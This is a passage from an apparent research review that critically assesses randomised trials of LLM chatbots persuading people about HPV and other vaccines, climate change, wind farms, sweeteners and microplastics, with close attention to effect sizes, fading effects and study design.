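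The trial may also have made chatbots look better or worse than they are compared with text. Fewer parents in the chatbot groups finished the session, according to ReachMD. If the most sceptical parents left when a chatbot began arguing with them, the results would overstate how persuasive it was. But the researchers also made everyone in the text group keep the page open for three minutes. In Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026), Sehgal says that parents may or may not choose to read a health agency's page for that long. A chatbot could do more good than an equally persuasive leaflet if more people were willing to use it.

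### Intentions rose, but vaccinations did not

Neither the chatbots nor the text increased the share of parents who reported having their child vaccinated within 45 days. Nor did they increase donations to an immunisation charity or clicks on a link to book a pharmacy appointment. Parents' intentions to vaccinate the child against flu and COVID-19 stayed much the same, as did their scores on a scale of general vaccine hesitancy. The conversations apparently changed parents' plans for one vaccine but not their broader views on vaccination.

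The results for behaviour are weaker evidence than those for intentions because so few people acted. Hardly anyone in any group clicked the booking link. At 45 days, the preprint's estimate for vaccination is 3 percentage points higher with the default chatbot than with no message, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The true effect could therefore be zero or a rise of 6 or 7 points, which a health agency would be very pleased with. Also, 45 days may be too short for some parents to arrange an appointment, a consent form or a lift to the clinic for their child.

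The findings may not carry over to vaccines for younger children. When parents rated the importance of 13 possible reasons for not vaccinating against HPV, side effects scored highest of the specific reasons, at 70 out of 100, and the child not being sexually active scored 64. That last reason doesn't apply to the MMR vaccine. It may also be easier to answer than a belief that vaccines cause autism, because a chatbot only has to explain that the HPV vaccine works best before any exposure to the virus.

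### A larger comparison with a CDC brochure

An American team, Xu and colleagues, initially reached a more optimistic conclusion. They compared conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, an LLM slightly older than GPT-4o, with a brochure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). As Sehgal and colleagues describe the initial preprint, the chatbot raised parents' intentions to vaccinate against HPV by 4 points more than the brochure for sons and 3.5 points more for daughters. But parents had to spend only one minute with the brochure, while they talked to the chatbot for an average of twelve, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of extra time thinking about HPV.

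The current version, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, reports a trial of 7,368 Americans recruited in October 2025. All of them initially scored below 75 out of 100 on HPV vaccine intent. Each participant talked to GPT-4 Turbo about the vaccine, read the CDC brochure, or talked to GPT-4 Turbo about something unrelated.

| Increase compared with the unrelated conversation | For sons | For daughters |
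|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 9.7 points | 7.7 points |
| CDC brochure | 8.0 points | 5.5 points |

The chatbot's lead had shrunk to about 2 points and was no longer statistically significant. The published figures imply that its true advantage is between −1 and 5 points for both sons and daughters. That range includes both no advantage and one as large as the initial preprint found. It overlaps with Sehgal and colleagues' results for the default chatbot, which range from 7 points worse than the official text to 3 points better. The two trials no longer disagree in any important way. A chatbot instructed to persuade seems about as good as a decent leaflet, and may be a little better.

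Some participants did not yet have children, so their answers concerned a decision that might be ten or fifteen years away. A hypothetical intention is presumably easier to change than a real one. The trial also measured intentions only at the end of the session, so its results can't confirm or contradict Sehgal and colleagues' finding that the leaflet's effect lasted longer.

The chatbot was, however, significantly more likely than the brochure to produce increases of more than 30 points. Because the averages were so similar, this suggests that the chatbot worked very well for a minority and did little for many others. The researchers looked for this pattern after the trial, so it needs confirmation in a new sample.

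The timing of the first rating could also affect such results. Sehgal and colleagues asked parents for their intentions about two weeks before the conversation, whereas in many earlier studies participants gave both ratings in one sitting. A short gap makes it easier for participants to guess which answer would please the researchers. Such guessing inflates the measured effect when the comparison group received no message or talked about something else. It should matter much less when a chatbot is compared with a leaflet, since both make the study's purpose obvious.

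### More appointments in China, without a change in attitudes

Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest result for behaviour in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*. They studied 2,671 parents in Shanghai and Anhui Province whose daughters, mostly aged 12 to 15, had neither received the HPV vaccine nor booked it. They randomly assigned 180 school classes, so all participating parents in a class were in the same group. Parents in half of the classes got access to a chatbot for two weeks, while the others got only the usual local promotion of the vaccine.

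The chatbot used GPT-4 and a database that public health experts had checked, which included prices, clinics and how to book. Parents asked their own questions, so this trial resembled ordinary information seeking more than the American trials did, although the researchers designed the chatbot to increase vaccination.

Within two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had booked or obtained a vaccination for their daughter, compared with 1.8% in the comparison group. Most of the difference was in bookings, with 75 parents in the chatbot group and 24 in the comparison group reporting an appointment. Official records showed that 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the comparison group had received the vaccine. Hou and colleagues counted appointments because the most popular version of the vaccine was scarce, and families often had to wait half a year or longer for it. In the chatbot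 group, 49% of parents had consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% in the comparison group.

Participants' attitudes hardly changed. The share willing to vaccinate fell in both groups, from 74% to 71% with the chatbot and from 72% to 68% without it. The share with high confidence in the vaccine rose by 5 percentage points in the chatbot group and 2.5 in the other, but the difference was not significant. Scores on a ten-question test of knowledge about HPV rose by 0.7 points more with the chatbot than without it.

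The Chinese trial found a change in behaviour without a clear change in attitudes, and Sehgal and colleagues found the reverse. The parents' starting points probably explain much of this difference. Nearly three quarters of the Chinese parents were already willing to vaccinate, so they could book an appointment without changing their minds once they knew where to go and what it cost. The parents in Sehgal and colleagues' trial mostly did not intend to vaccinate, and even after rising from 28 to 40 out of 100, their intention was still too low to make booking an appointment likely.

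Exposure time is a less likely explanation. The typical Chinese parent logged in once during the two weeks, and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes, about as long as the three-minute conversations.

The comparison group matters more. Hou and colleagues sent parents the chatbot link every four days, and acknowledge that the reminders alone may have kept the vaccine on parents' minds, but they did not send the other group a leaflet on the same schedule. The study therefore shows that a chatbot with reminders produced more bookings than usual practice, but not that the chatbot was necessary. Trust in AI may also have helped, as Sehgal and colleagues note that it is more than twice as high in China as in the countries they studied. Results could differ where the vaccine is free and schools provide it, because parents there have much less to find out or arrange.

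A planned University of Maryland project may narrow the gap between these designs. According to Maryland Today's *UMD Researchers Will Use AI to Help Boost HPV Vaccine Confidence*, the team plans to compare a chatbot with a CDC pamphlet online, then run a trial in clinical settings in Baltimore, including paediatricians' offices.

### COVID-19 and flu vaccines in Hong Kong

Two recent trials in Hong Kong also found that attitudes and behaviour do not always change together. Both chatbots relied on structured dialogue, so the trials provide little evidence about LLMs.

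For *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 177 adults who had refused a COVID-19 vaccine or had taken one only because of a mandate. Half took a five-week online course with a chatbot that used techniques from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people explore their own reasons for change. The others received weekly links to government websites on the same subjects.

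Hesitancy, the main outcome, did not fall significantly more in the chatbot group. Readiness to be vaccinated did improve more (d = 0.52 after the course), as did confidence in vaccines and trust in the government's information. These gains are hard to interpret because the group received the course and the chatbot together, so either could have produced them. The researchers also report removing "the 30% top outliers" from the outcomes, which could easily alter the results of a trial this small.

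*Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* (Wong, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger effect. The study included 610 adults of Indian, Pakistani or Nepali origin who had not recently been vaccinated. The intervention group used an app with a scripted chatbot, which reminded people about vaccination and helped them find a centre and book an appointment. This group could also contact a research assistant. Three months after the programme ended, 68% of the group had received a flu vaccine, compared with 2% of those on a waiting list for the app.

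For COVID-19 vaccines the figures were 2.3% and 0.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet before the trial, participants were slightly more inclined to get a COVID-19 vaccine than a flu vaccine, with average intentions of 6.8 and 6.2 on the study's scale. Confidence in both vaccines rose by about the same amount. A change in attitudes alone can't explain the large rise in flu vaccinations, because COVID-19 vaccinations should then have risen too.

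The size of the flu result also calls for some caution. Wong and colleagues randomly assigned clusters of people, not individuals, so a local vaccination drive could have affected many participants in one group at once. They cite another Hong Kong trial with much more modest results, in which a chatbot sent health videos to people aged 65 and over. In that trial, 50.5% of the intervention group got a flu vaccine, compared with 35.5% of the control group.

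### Did prior hesitancy affect the results?

These trials provide little evidence on whether the most hesitant people respond more or less than others. Most of them did not test whether the effect depended on prior hesitancy, and a sample large enough to detect an average effect may be much too small to detect such a difference.

When researchers compare a chatbot's effect on the more hesitant half of their participants with its effect on the less hesitant half, the margin of error on the difference is about twice the margin on the average effect. Each half's estimate uses half as many people, so its margin is about 1.4 times that of the overall effect. Subtracting one estimate from the other combines their errors, which multiplies the margin by 1.4 again.

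In Xu and colleagues' trial, the chatbot's effect on intentions for sons was 9.7 points, plus or minus 2.8. A difference in effect between the more hesitant and less hesitant halves of participants would have to exceed roughly 5.7 points to be significant. If the more hesitant half had moved by 7 points and the less hesitant half by 12, the trial would probably not have detected the difference, even with more than 7,000 people.

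| Trial | What the researchers examined | Could it detect moderation by prior hesitancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Altay and colleagues | The effect among the most negative third, which was still positive | Poorly: a positive effect in one third does not show whether it differs from the rest |
| Brand and Stafford | Whether people "against" the vaccines moved less than neutral people; they did | No: there was no untreated group |
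| Sehgal and colleagues | 15 characteristics, including trust in health agencies and parents' own COVID-19 vaccination, but not prior HPV intention | Only a very large difference |
| Xu and colleagues | No test of moderation in the abstract | Only a difference of about 6 points or more |
| Hou and colleagues | Demographic and regional subgroups | Unlikely: only 117 parents booked or obtained a vaccination |
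| Li and colleagues | Change over time in the two groups | No: 177 people, all hesitant |
| Wong and colleagues | Season of recruitment | Unlikely for COVID-19: only 9 people were vaccinated |

Sehgal and colleagues found that effects did not differ significantly by any of the characteristics they tested, but they note that they had not designed the trial to detect such differences. In their preprint, the default chatbot's effect was 2 points smaller among parents who had been vaccinated against COVID-19 than among those who had not, but the true difference could be anything from 10 points smaller to 6 points larger. They used prior intention to vaccinate against HPV, the most direct measure of parents' initial attitudes, only as a covariate, so the trial did not test whether firm refusers responded differently from parents who were nearly persuaded.

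*Designing for Adolescent Voice in Health Decisions* (2026) describes a trial of an animated HPV adviser for parents and adolescents. The trial aimed to enrol 875 parent-adolescent pairs but randomly assigned only 21, far too few to show whether the adviser changed their views on vaccination.

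## How far do conversations with a chatbot move views on climate change?

A chatbot instructed to answer a person's own doubts about climate change can weaken those doubts and make general attitudes to climate action somewhat more favourable, but much of the change disappears within weeks. Chatbots that talk about the environment more generally have changed views little more than a written text or no conversation. Most trials that measured behaviour or support for climate policies detected no change in either.

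### Answering a person's own reservation

Parents in the HPV trials all faced the same decision, but doubts about climate change are more varied. Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, therefore first asked people to describe their main reservation. Among the 1,947 people who had one, the most common was that climate change has natural causes (15%), followed by feeling overwhelmed by the problem (10%) and worry about the economic consequences of climate policies (8%). Only the first disputes the science, and people who feel overwhelmed may accept all of it.

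The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three groups:

- a conversation with an LLM instructed to address the person's reservation;
- a conversation with the LLM about an unrelated topic;
- the same kind of unrelated conversation, followed by a fixed text about the scientific consensus on climate change.

Unlike the consensus text, the tailored conversation significantly reduced people's conviction in their reservation. Both made general attitudes more favourable to climate action, but the conversation had a significantly larger effect, particularly on willingness to make sacrifices to address climate change.

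The comparison on reservations put the consensus text at somewhat of a disadvantage, because telling people that scientists agree about the cause of global warming doesn't address a worry about jobs or a feeling of helplessness. A text written for each common reservation would have been a fairer comparison, as the leaflets were in the HPV trials. The comparison on general attitudes is more even, although the conversation probably gave people more to read and think about than the text did.

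Roughly 35% to 40% of the conversation's initial effect remained after one month. How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the initial effect. An initial change of 10 points out of 100 would leave about 4, and a change of 3 points would leave about 1.

As in the vaccine trials, some of the immediate effect may come from participants guessing what the researchers wanted. Remshard and colleagues raise this concern about the trial and others. The effect after a month is harder to explain by such guessing, though some participants may have remembered what the conversation was for.

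### Prior beliefs made no clear difference, but party did

Czarnek and colleagues found that the conversation's effect did not depend on people's prior beliefs. But it reduced Republicans' reservations less than those of Independents or Democrats, though still substantially.

Both results can be true, because people with the same belief about climate change can belong to different parties. Suppose a Republican and a Democrat each rate the seriousness of climate change at 50 out of 100. The Republican's main reservation is the cost of climate policies, and the Democrat's is that the problem feels too big. If facts do less to ease the worry about cost than the feeling that the problem is too big, the conversation will move the Republican less, even though both started with the same rating. Republicans may also have had less trust in the chatbot or in the scientists whose work it described.

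Like most of the vaccine trials, this one may have been too small to detect modest differences in effect between people with different prior attitudes. If the three groups were about equal in size, the effects on the more and less sceptical halves would have had to differ by roughly 0.2 standard deviations to be significantly different, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's first answers. The trial is therefore better evidence that sceptics can change their views than that they change them as much as everyone else.

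### Why another team found less

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Hornsey and colleagues at the University of Queensland studied climate sceptics who talked to ChatGPT. The effects on sceptics' views were small, inconsistent and prone to fade, according to *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?*, Scimex's summary for journalists. The researchers thought that ChatGPT could shift attitudes modestly, especially with personalised information in a natural style, but that it was no "silver bullet".

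Remshard and colleagues compare the two teams' work and report that the effect in the Australian research had gone completely after two weeks.

| | Czarnek and colleagues | Hornsey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | People with any reservation about climate change or climate action | Climate sceptics |
| Main subject of the measurements | The person's own reservation, plus general attitudes | General scepticism about climate change |
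| Comparison | An unrelated chat, with or without a consensus text | A press release summarising a climate science report |
| Effect remaining | About 36% after a month | None after two weeks |

The difference in outcome measures probably matters most. After a conversation, a sceptic might accept that the sun does not explain recent warming but still doubt climate models and distrust the people who run them. Their conviction in the original reservation would fall a lot, but their general scepticism might barely change.

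The comparison groups also differed. Reading a press release about climate science may also make people a little less sceptical, which would narrow the gap between them and the ChatGPT group. An unrelated chat is unlikely to do this. But the difference in comparison groups can't be the whole explanation, because Czarnek and colleagues' chatbot also did better than a text about climate science.

Participants' scepticism probably isn't the main reason that the sample of sceptics shifted less than the one that included people who were merely overwhelmed. If it were, the effect in Czarnek and colleagues' trial should have varied with prior beliefs, and they found no sign that it did.

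The two results on persistence may conflict less than they appear to, because an effect that has partly faded can be too small to detect. If a conversation initially reduces scepticism by 0.2 standard deviations and 36% of that remains, the later effect is about 0.07 standard deviations. Researchers would need around 3,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it, and in a smaller study it would often look like no effect.

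### Conversations about the environment in general

Two other trials tested chatbots that did not start from a particular doubt. Their results were weaker still.

In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) analysed data from 1,129 US adults, each randomly assigned to read a fixed text or talk to either an ordinary or a personalised chatbot. All three encouraged environmentally friendly behaviour, particularly using less single-use plastic. Each version used one of four approaches, such as appealing to moral values or asking people to imagine their future selves. Conversations with both chatbots lasted five rounds.

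Participants' answers about their climate change beliefs, support for climate policies and intentions barely differed between the chatbots and the text. There were two small exceptions. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on a 7-point scale of attitudes to green consumption by about 0.07 points more than the text, but the personalised chatbot's difference from the text was not statistically significant. The personalised chatbot slightly raised intentions when it talked about people's future selves. With so many outcomes and approaches tested, two such results could easily be due to chance.

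The paper's much larger figures come from an analysis that combined the real participants with about twice as many simulated ones. These figures include a rise of about 3 points out of 100 in belief in climate change with the ordinary chatbot.

The personalised chatbot may have tailored its messages to the wrong details. It spent its first two rounds asking about things like age, hobbies and location, and only then asked what stopped the person from living more sustainably. That left little time to respond to the answer. Czarnek and colleagues' chatbot had the person's main reservation from the start. The personalised chatbot's trial also had a stricter comparison, because its fixed text used the same persuasive approaches as the chatbots. The trial had no group that read nothing about the environment, so it can't show how much effect the text itself had.

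*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) randomly assigned 576 US adults to have no conversation, to talk with a text chatbot, or to talk with one of four animated characters that spoke aloud: a beluga whale, the climate activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman. The conversations were about sustainability and lasted at least five minutes, and every chatbot had access to facts about packaging. The text chatbot had a neutral personality and none of the persuasive strategies written for the named characters.

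Beforehand and afterwards, participants chose between products with more and less packaging in four categories. They also answered questions about green consumption on a 7-point scale.

| Group | Change in low-packaging choices (out of 4) | Change in green attitudes (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | +1.00 | +0.61 |
| Greta Thunberg | +1.07 | +0.52 |
| Emma Watson | +0.89 | +0.34 |
| Unnamed woman | +0.94 | +0.29 |
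| Text chatbot | +0.62 | +0.20 |
| No conversation | +0.57 | +0.27 |

People who had no conversation also made greener choices the second time. After adjusting for first answers and personal characteristics, the difference between the text chatbot and no conversation was close to zero on both measures. The confidence interval for attitudes extends only to 0.14 points in the chatbot's favour, equivalent to about 2 points on a 100-point scale, so any benefit to attitudes was probably small.

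All four talking characters increased low-packaging choices compared with no conversation, by between 0.4 and 0.6 products. Only the whale significantly improved attitudes, by 0.36 points, or about 6 points on a 100-point scale. The unnamed woman is the best comparison with the text chatbot because both had the same facts and a neutral personality. She increased low-packaging choices more than the text chatbot did, but not green attitudes, so the voice and face may have drawn attention to packaging without changing how much people cared about the environment. The products cost the same and nobody bought anything, so it was easy for people to choose what the conversation had encouraged.

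About two months later, half of the participants returned. Those assigned to the whale still chose more low-packaging products than those who had no conversation, by about 0.7 out of 4. Some of them may have talked to it again in a session between the two surveys, so this does not show that the effect of one conversation lasted two months. The whale's effect was not clearly larger than that of the other characters.

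### Policy support and behaviour

The trial results are less encouraging for policy support and personal action than for doubts about climate change. A person can give up a doubt without supporting a carbon tax, and can support the tax without changing what they buy.

| Outcome | What happened after conversations with chatbots |
|---|---|
| The person's stated reservation | It weakened in Czarnek and colleagues' trial |
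| General climate attitudes | They improved in the same trial; in Hornsey and colleagues' research, scepticism fell and then returned |
| Support for climate policies | No detectable change in the trials by Remshard and colleagues, Doudkin and colleagues, or Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn |
| Behaviour, or a simulation of it | Talking characters changed simulated shopping choices, but no group pledged significantly more to climate causes |

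Willingness to make sacrifices, which rose in Czarnek and colleagues' trial, belongs somewhere between the second row and the last. People are saying what they would accept, and they can say so without giving anything up.

One reason for the pattern may be that people mainly change their minds about whatever they discussed, so a conversation about shampoo bottles gives them little reason to reconsider energy policy. Sehgal and colleagues' chatbots raised parents' intentions for the HPV vaccine, but not for flu or COVID-19 vaccines. Hewitt and colleagues found that views on policies shifted when those policies were the topic.

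Emotional messages written by an LLM have not solved the problem. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026), 1,654 US parents read about two possible versions of 2050, one with strong climate action and one without. Some read a factual report, while others read letters that an AI wrote in the voice of either an unnamed person living in 2050 or their own child, using the child's name, age and location. The letters were not a conversation, but they tested the kind of personal appeal a chatbot could make.

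Both kinds of letter increased empathy for future generations. Neither had a detectable effect on support for a package of climate policies, and the confidence intervals extend to a rise of about 0.2 points on the rating scale at most. Parents could also keep a real 50-cent bonus or give it to a tree-planting charity. The share who donated was an estimated 3 or 4 percentage points higher with the letters than with the report, a difference that could be due to chance. The letters also made the better future seem less likely, perhaps because a vivid story of success sounded too good to be true.

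Real donations are hard to change with any short message. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026) tested many well-known written appeals on Americans and found several that persuaded people but none that increased donations to environmental causes. The lack of an effect on giving is therefore not specific to chatbots. In the shorter trials, some behaviour had little chance to change. Doudkin and colleagues asked people about their use of single-use plastic in the same session as the conversation, before they had been shopping again.

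### Would sceptics read the answer?

Researchers pay participants, so a climate sceptic in a trial has a reason to keep talking to a chatbot that disagrees with them. At home, they can close the chat or never ask about climate change. Suppose a conversation moves sceptics by 5 points, but only one in 20 would have it unpaid. Even if the trial measured the 5 points accurately, the average change among all sceptics would be a quarter of a point. The few who would have the conversation unpaid might be the easiest to persuade.

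Sceptics may also have reasons to avoid a second conversation. The University of Wisconsin–Madison reports that in Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-3 tended to tell people who disagreed about climate change that they were wrong and to offer evidence. In the study of letters from the future, parents were paid to take part, but 32% of those who passed the quality checks did not read both versions of 2050, and Powdthavee and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. The final group sizes suggest that about four in five of those given the factual report read both versions, compared with about three in five of those given the letters. If the parents who finished the letters were unusually interested in the climate, the results would probably overstate the letters' effect.

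Bago, Muller and Bonnefon (2025), in *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science*, tried to make sceptics more willing to read news articles about climate science. They used Llama 3, an open LLM from 2024, to rewrite the headlines to be less off-putting to sceptics. One original headline said that aircraft turbulence was worsening with climate change and that studying birds could help. The new headline was "Birds may hold the key to predicting turbulent skies", and the text of the article stayed the same.

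The researchers showed 2,000 US adults a simulated social media feed of 20 headlines, 11 of them about climate change. Half saw the original climate headlines and half saw the rewritten ones. All participants voted each headline up or down, then bookmarked ten articles to read later. Participants counted as sceptics if they said global warming was mostly natural or was not happening.

| Change with rewritten headlines | Sceptics | People who accepted human-caused warming |
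|---|---|---|
| Upvotes | up about 10 percentage points | almost none |
| Bookmarks | up about 6 points, not significant | down about 4 points, not significant |

The effect on both measures depended significantly on prior belief and was strongest among the most sceptical. Bookmarking is the better measure of wanting to read something, but the significant difference there between sceptics and others may partly reflect a fall in bookmarking among the others. The evidence that rewriting headlines made sceptics bookmark more climate articles is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Bago and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 1,000 sceptics and 350 headlines to detect an effect of that size reliably, but they had fewer than 500 sceptics and 28 rewritten headlines.

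Participants also could not avoid the subject, because they had to bookmark ten articles and only nine of the headlines were not about climate change. They then read one of their climate articles in full. Afterwards, their average agreement that climate change is happening, is caused by humans and is a threat had risen by between 0.8 and 2.7 points out of 100. These averages include everybody, not just sceptics, and there was no comparison group that read nothing. The researchers also reminded people of their earlier answers before inviting them to make changes, which may have encouraged some to show that they had learned something.

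The rise in belief was no larger for people who had seen rewritten headlines, so rewriting could help only by getting more sceptics to open an article. If an extra 6% of sceptics read one, and reading raised each one's belief by 2.7 points, the average rise across all sceptics would be less than 0.2 points. The effect could add up if news sites rewrote headlines every day, but the experiment did not test repeated exposure.

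The rewritten headlines also had drawbacks. Sceptics seemed more likely to regret bookmarking an article with a rewritten headline, although this was significant in only two of four analyses. A professional fact-checker rejected 19 of the 47 headlines that had passed an earlier test with sceptics, judging them not accurate or relevant enough, even though Llama 3 had classed them all as not misleading. Many people read a headline without opening the article, so a version that leaves out climate change removes the only climate information they would have seen.

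## What is known about microplastics, sweeteners and infrastructure?

There is very little direct evidence on whether chatbots change attitudes to microplastics, artificial sweeteners or road projects. Xue and colleagues had people ask ChatGPT about all three, but the study used different questions before and after and had no control group. The evidence on wind farms is better. After talking to ChatGPT, opponents of wind farms agreed less with false claims about them and supported wind policies more, although some of the change faded and ordinary written information sometimes worked just as well.

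### What would an accurate change look like?

Microplastics are pieces of plastic smaller than 5 millimetres. Researchers have found them in human blood, placentas and breast milk, but their full effect on health is unknown, according to *Carbon Recycling of High Value Bioplastics*, a 2024 review. *The microbiota–gut–brain axis in mental and neurodegenerative disorders*, a 2025 review, gives estimates of 0.1 to 5 grams a week for the amount people take in. It also describes a post-mortem study that found 7 to 30 times more plastic in the brain's frontal cortex than in the liver or kidneys, and more in people with dementia than in others. Dementia may weaken the barrier that normally keeps particles out of the brain, so the study does not show that plastic causes the disease. Some chemists also dispute the amounts, because fat, which is abundant in the brain, can be misread as polyethylene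 in a common test.

The evidence on aspartame, a sweetener in many diet drinks, is more reassuring. In July 2023 the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO) classed it as "possibly carcinogenic", based on limited evidence about liver cancer. A joint committee of the WHO and the UN's food agency kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The agency assessed how strong the evidence is that aspartame can cause cancer at all, while the committee assessed how much people can safely consume. An adult weighing 70 kilograms would exceed the limit only by drinking more than 9 to 14 cans of diet drink a day. People with phenylketonuria, a rare inherited disorder, have to avoid aspartame. The WHO also advises against using sweeteners to control weight, because it found no long-term benefit. Some studies link sweeteners to diabetes and heart disease, but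 this may be because people already at risk are more likely to switch to them.

Ratings of concern or safety don't show whether a chatbot informed or misled someone, because that depends on what the person believed before and after. If a chatbot made people more worried about microplastics and less worried about sweeteners, it would make views more accurate for someone who had thought that microplastics never enter the human body and that a daily diet cola causes cancer, but less accurate for someone who already thought that microplastics were a proven cause of dementia and that sweeteners were harmless in any amount.

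### What the study of all three issues can add

A higher score on the questions Xue and colleagues asked after the conversation did not necessarily mean that a participant was better informed. To get the highest score for sweeteners, a participant had to agree strongly that sweeteners are "completely safe". Someone with an accurate view of the evidence would probably score somewhat lower. The microplastics questions were all about how concerned the participant was, so learning how uncertain the evidence on human health is could lower a participant's score.

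The first microplastics question was about environmental impacts, while the later ones also covered human health and plastic building up in the body. People may hold quite different views on the environmental and health effects. In *What does the public think about microplastics?*, about half of the respondents mentioned consequences when asked what came to mind, but these were mostly environmental, and only a few were personal. A participant could therefore answer the first question with a firm opinion about pollution and the later ones with a newly formed opinion about health.

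The tasks also differed in how balanced they were. For sweeteners, participants read that some neighbours were concerned about safety and others considered them a good alternative to sugar. For highways, the researchers asked for pros and cons. For microplastics, they read that all the neighbours were anxious, and they had to find out about the environmental impact and how to reduce it. This task invited ChatGPT to describe a problem and offer solutions.

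Some participants added their own slant. One who used the sweetener stevia asked for convincing information about "how awful artificial sweeteners are". In another conversation, ChatGPT called a proper filtration system the best way to reduce exposure to microplastics. That may be reasonable advice for someone who wants less plastic in their water, but it could easily make the danger seem better established than it is.

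ChatGPT's answers about sweeteners, microplastics and highways also contained about one fewer external link on average than its answers about COVID-19 boosters, climate change and immigration, after adjusting for other features of the conversation. Links are arguably more useful on the less familiar topics, where people know less that they could check an answer against.

### Nanoparticles in sunscreen

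Two German experiments on sunscreen are the closest comparison to sweeteners and microplastics, because they also concern a possible risk from an everyday product. Some sunscreens contain nanoparticles, extremely small particles that help block ultraviolet light. The researchers preregistered their plans for both experiments. They measured how far people believed a chatbot, but not whether it changed their attitudes to sunscreen.

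In the first experiment, 508 adults imagined that a friend wanted advice on buying sunscreen containing nanoparticles. They then read a conversation between a user and a fictional chatbot called ChatAI. The information was correct, and the conversation ended with a recommendation for the sunscreen. Half of the participants also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality.

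The disclaimer did not significantly reduce how trustworthy people found the chatbot (d of about 0.14) or how credible they found its information (about 0.12). The chatbot seemed slightly less objective with the disclaimer (about 0.2), but this was below 0.3, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth considering. The experiment had about a 92% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3, so it is good evidence against a large effect but not against a small one.

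Many participants may not have noticed the warning, since more than half failed a question about whether they had received information on the chatbot's data sources. But the results stayed much the same when the researchers excluded those who failed, so inattention is not the whole explanation. The disclaimer was also very general. A warning that a particular sentence about nanoparticles was doubtful might have had more effect.

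People's existing views were much more strongly associated with their ratings of the chatbot than the disclaimer was. Those with a more favourable attitude to nanoparticles in sunscreen rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and objective, and its information as more credible. Attitudes to nanoparticles in sunscreen accounted for about 7% of the otherwise unexplained variation in trust and about 10% in credibility. Attitudes to chatbots accounted for about 23% and 21% respectively.

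The researchers call these attitudes "prior", but they measured them after participants had read the conversation. People who already liked the sunscreen may have found a recommendation of it more believable. Believing the chatbot may also have made people like the sunscreen more, in which case part of the association would be an effect of the conversation. Asking about nanoparticles beforehand would have helped to separate these explanations, and asking again afterwards would have measured attitude change.

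In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,059 adults to read the same information, attributed to either a chatbot, "ChatAI", or a human scientist, "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt". The text appeared either all at once or gradually, like a live chat.

| Rating (1–7) | Chatbot | Scientist | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the source | 5.11 | 5.64 | 0.50 |
| Credibility of the information | 4.96 | 5.38 | 0.32 |

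Participants considered the scientist more objective than the chatbot. The researchers had expected the chatbot to do better, because people might think that a machine has no opinions or interests of its own. Participants also trusted both sources more when the text appeared gradually, although the words were the same.

The scientist's greater credibility might have led to a larger change in attitudes, but the experiment can't show that it did. A reader who already used the sunscreen could find the answer completely credible without changing their attitude. Participants also only read a conversation, so they couldn't raise their own worries. Sunscreen is an easy case in some respects, since most participants saw little personal risk and had no strong view on it.

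### Wind farms

The most relevant evidence on infrastructure comes from *Evaluating generative AI's potential to dispel misinformation about wind farms* (Pearson, Hornsey and colleagues, 2026). In two preregistered experiments, a total of 2,405 people who held anti-wind-farm beliefs had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT. Matthew Hornsey also led the research on ChatGPT and climate sceptics.

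Afterwards, participants agreed less with misinformation about wind farms, were less confident in their opposing views and supported wind policies more. Fact-checking found no clear case of ChatGPT introducing misinformation, so participants probably weren't giving up false beliefs because of other false claims.

Policy support rose after these conversations, whereas several climate trials found no detectable change in support for climate policies. A likely reason for the difference is that these conversations and the policies were both about wind farms.

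However, some of the effects faded over time, and ChatGPT was not always more effective than static information. Similarly, in the HPV trials, a chatbot instructed to persuade did about as well as an official text. A good fact sheet might therefore be nearly as useful to a planning authority as a chatbot, if opponents read it.

Because the researchers selected people with anti-wind-farm beliefs, regression to the mean could account for part of the change between the first and second measurements. It should affect people who read static information equally, so comparing the two formats is a fairer test of the chatbot's own contribution. The researchers wrote in the preprint that the conversations "reduced agreement with misinformation", but in the published abstract they wrote more cautiously that participants "displayed reduced agreement" after them.

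Opposition to wind farms can also be part of a wider outlook. Winter, Hornsey and colleagues (2024), in *Public agreement with misinformation about wind farms*, found that a conspiracist worldview was the best predictor of agreement with false claims in three countries. According to the Leibniz Association's *How fake news is slowing down the energy transition*, people who think turbines harm health are also more likely to think they are economically inefficient, though the claims are largely unrelated. Correcting one claim may therefore leave someone with several other reasons to object.

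A change in support for wind policy doesn't show how people would respond to a particular project. Someone can favour more wind power nationally and object to turbines next to their house. The highway questions in Xue and colleagues' study have the same limitation, because they cover the benefits of reconstruction in general, not a specific road that would take someone's garden.

### Food and other new technologies

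Experiments on genetically modified (GM) food suggest how much a short written correction can persuade people, which is a useful comparison for chatbots. In one part of *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, about 1,200 people read an invented social media discussion in which someone made false claims about the safety of GM food. Those who also read a polite rebuttal had more favourable attitudes to GM food than those who did not (d = 0.65), and were more willing to buy it (d = 0.48). A hostile rebuttal increased willingness to buy by almost exactly the same amount.

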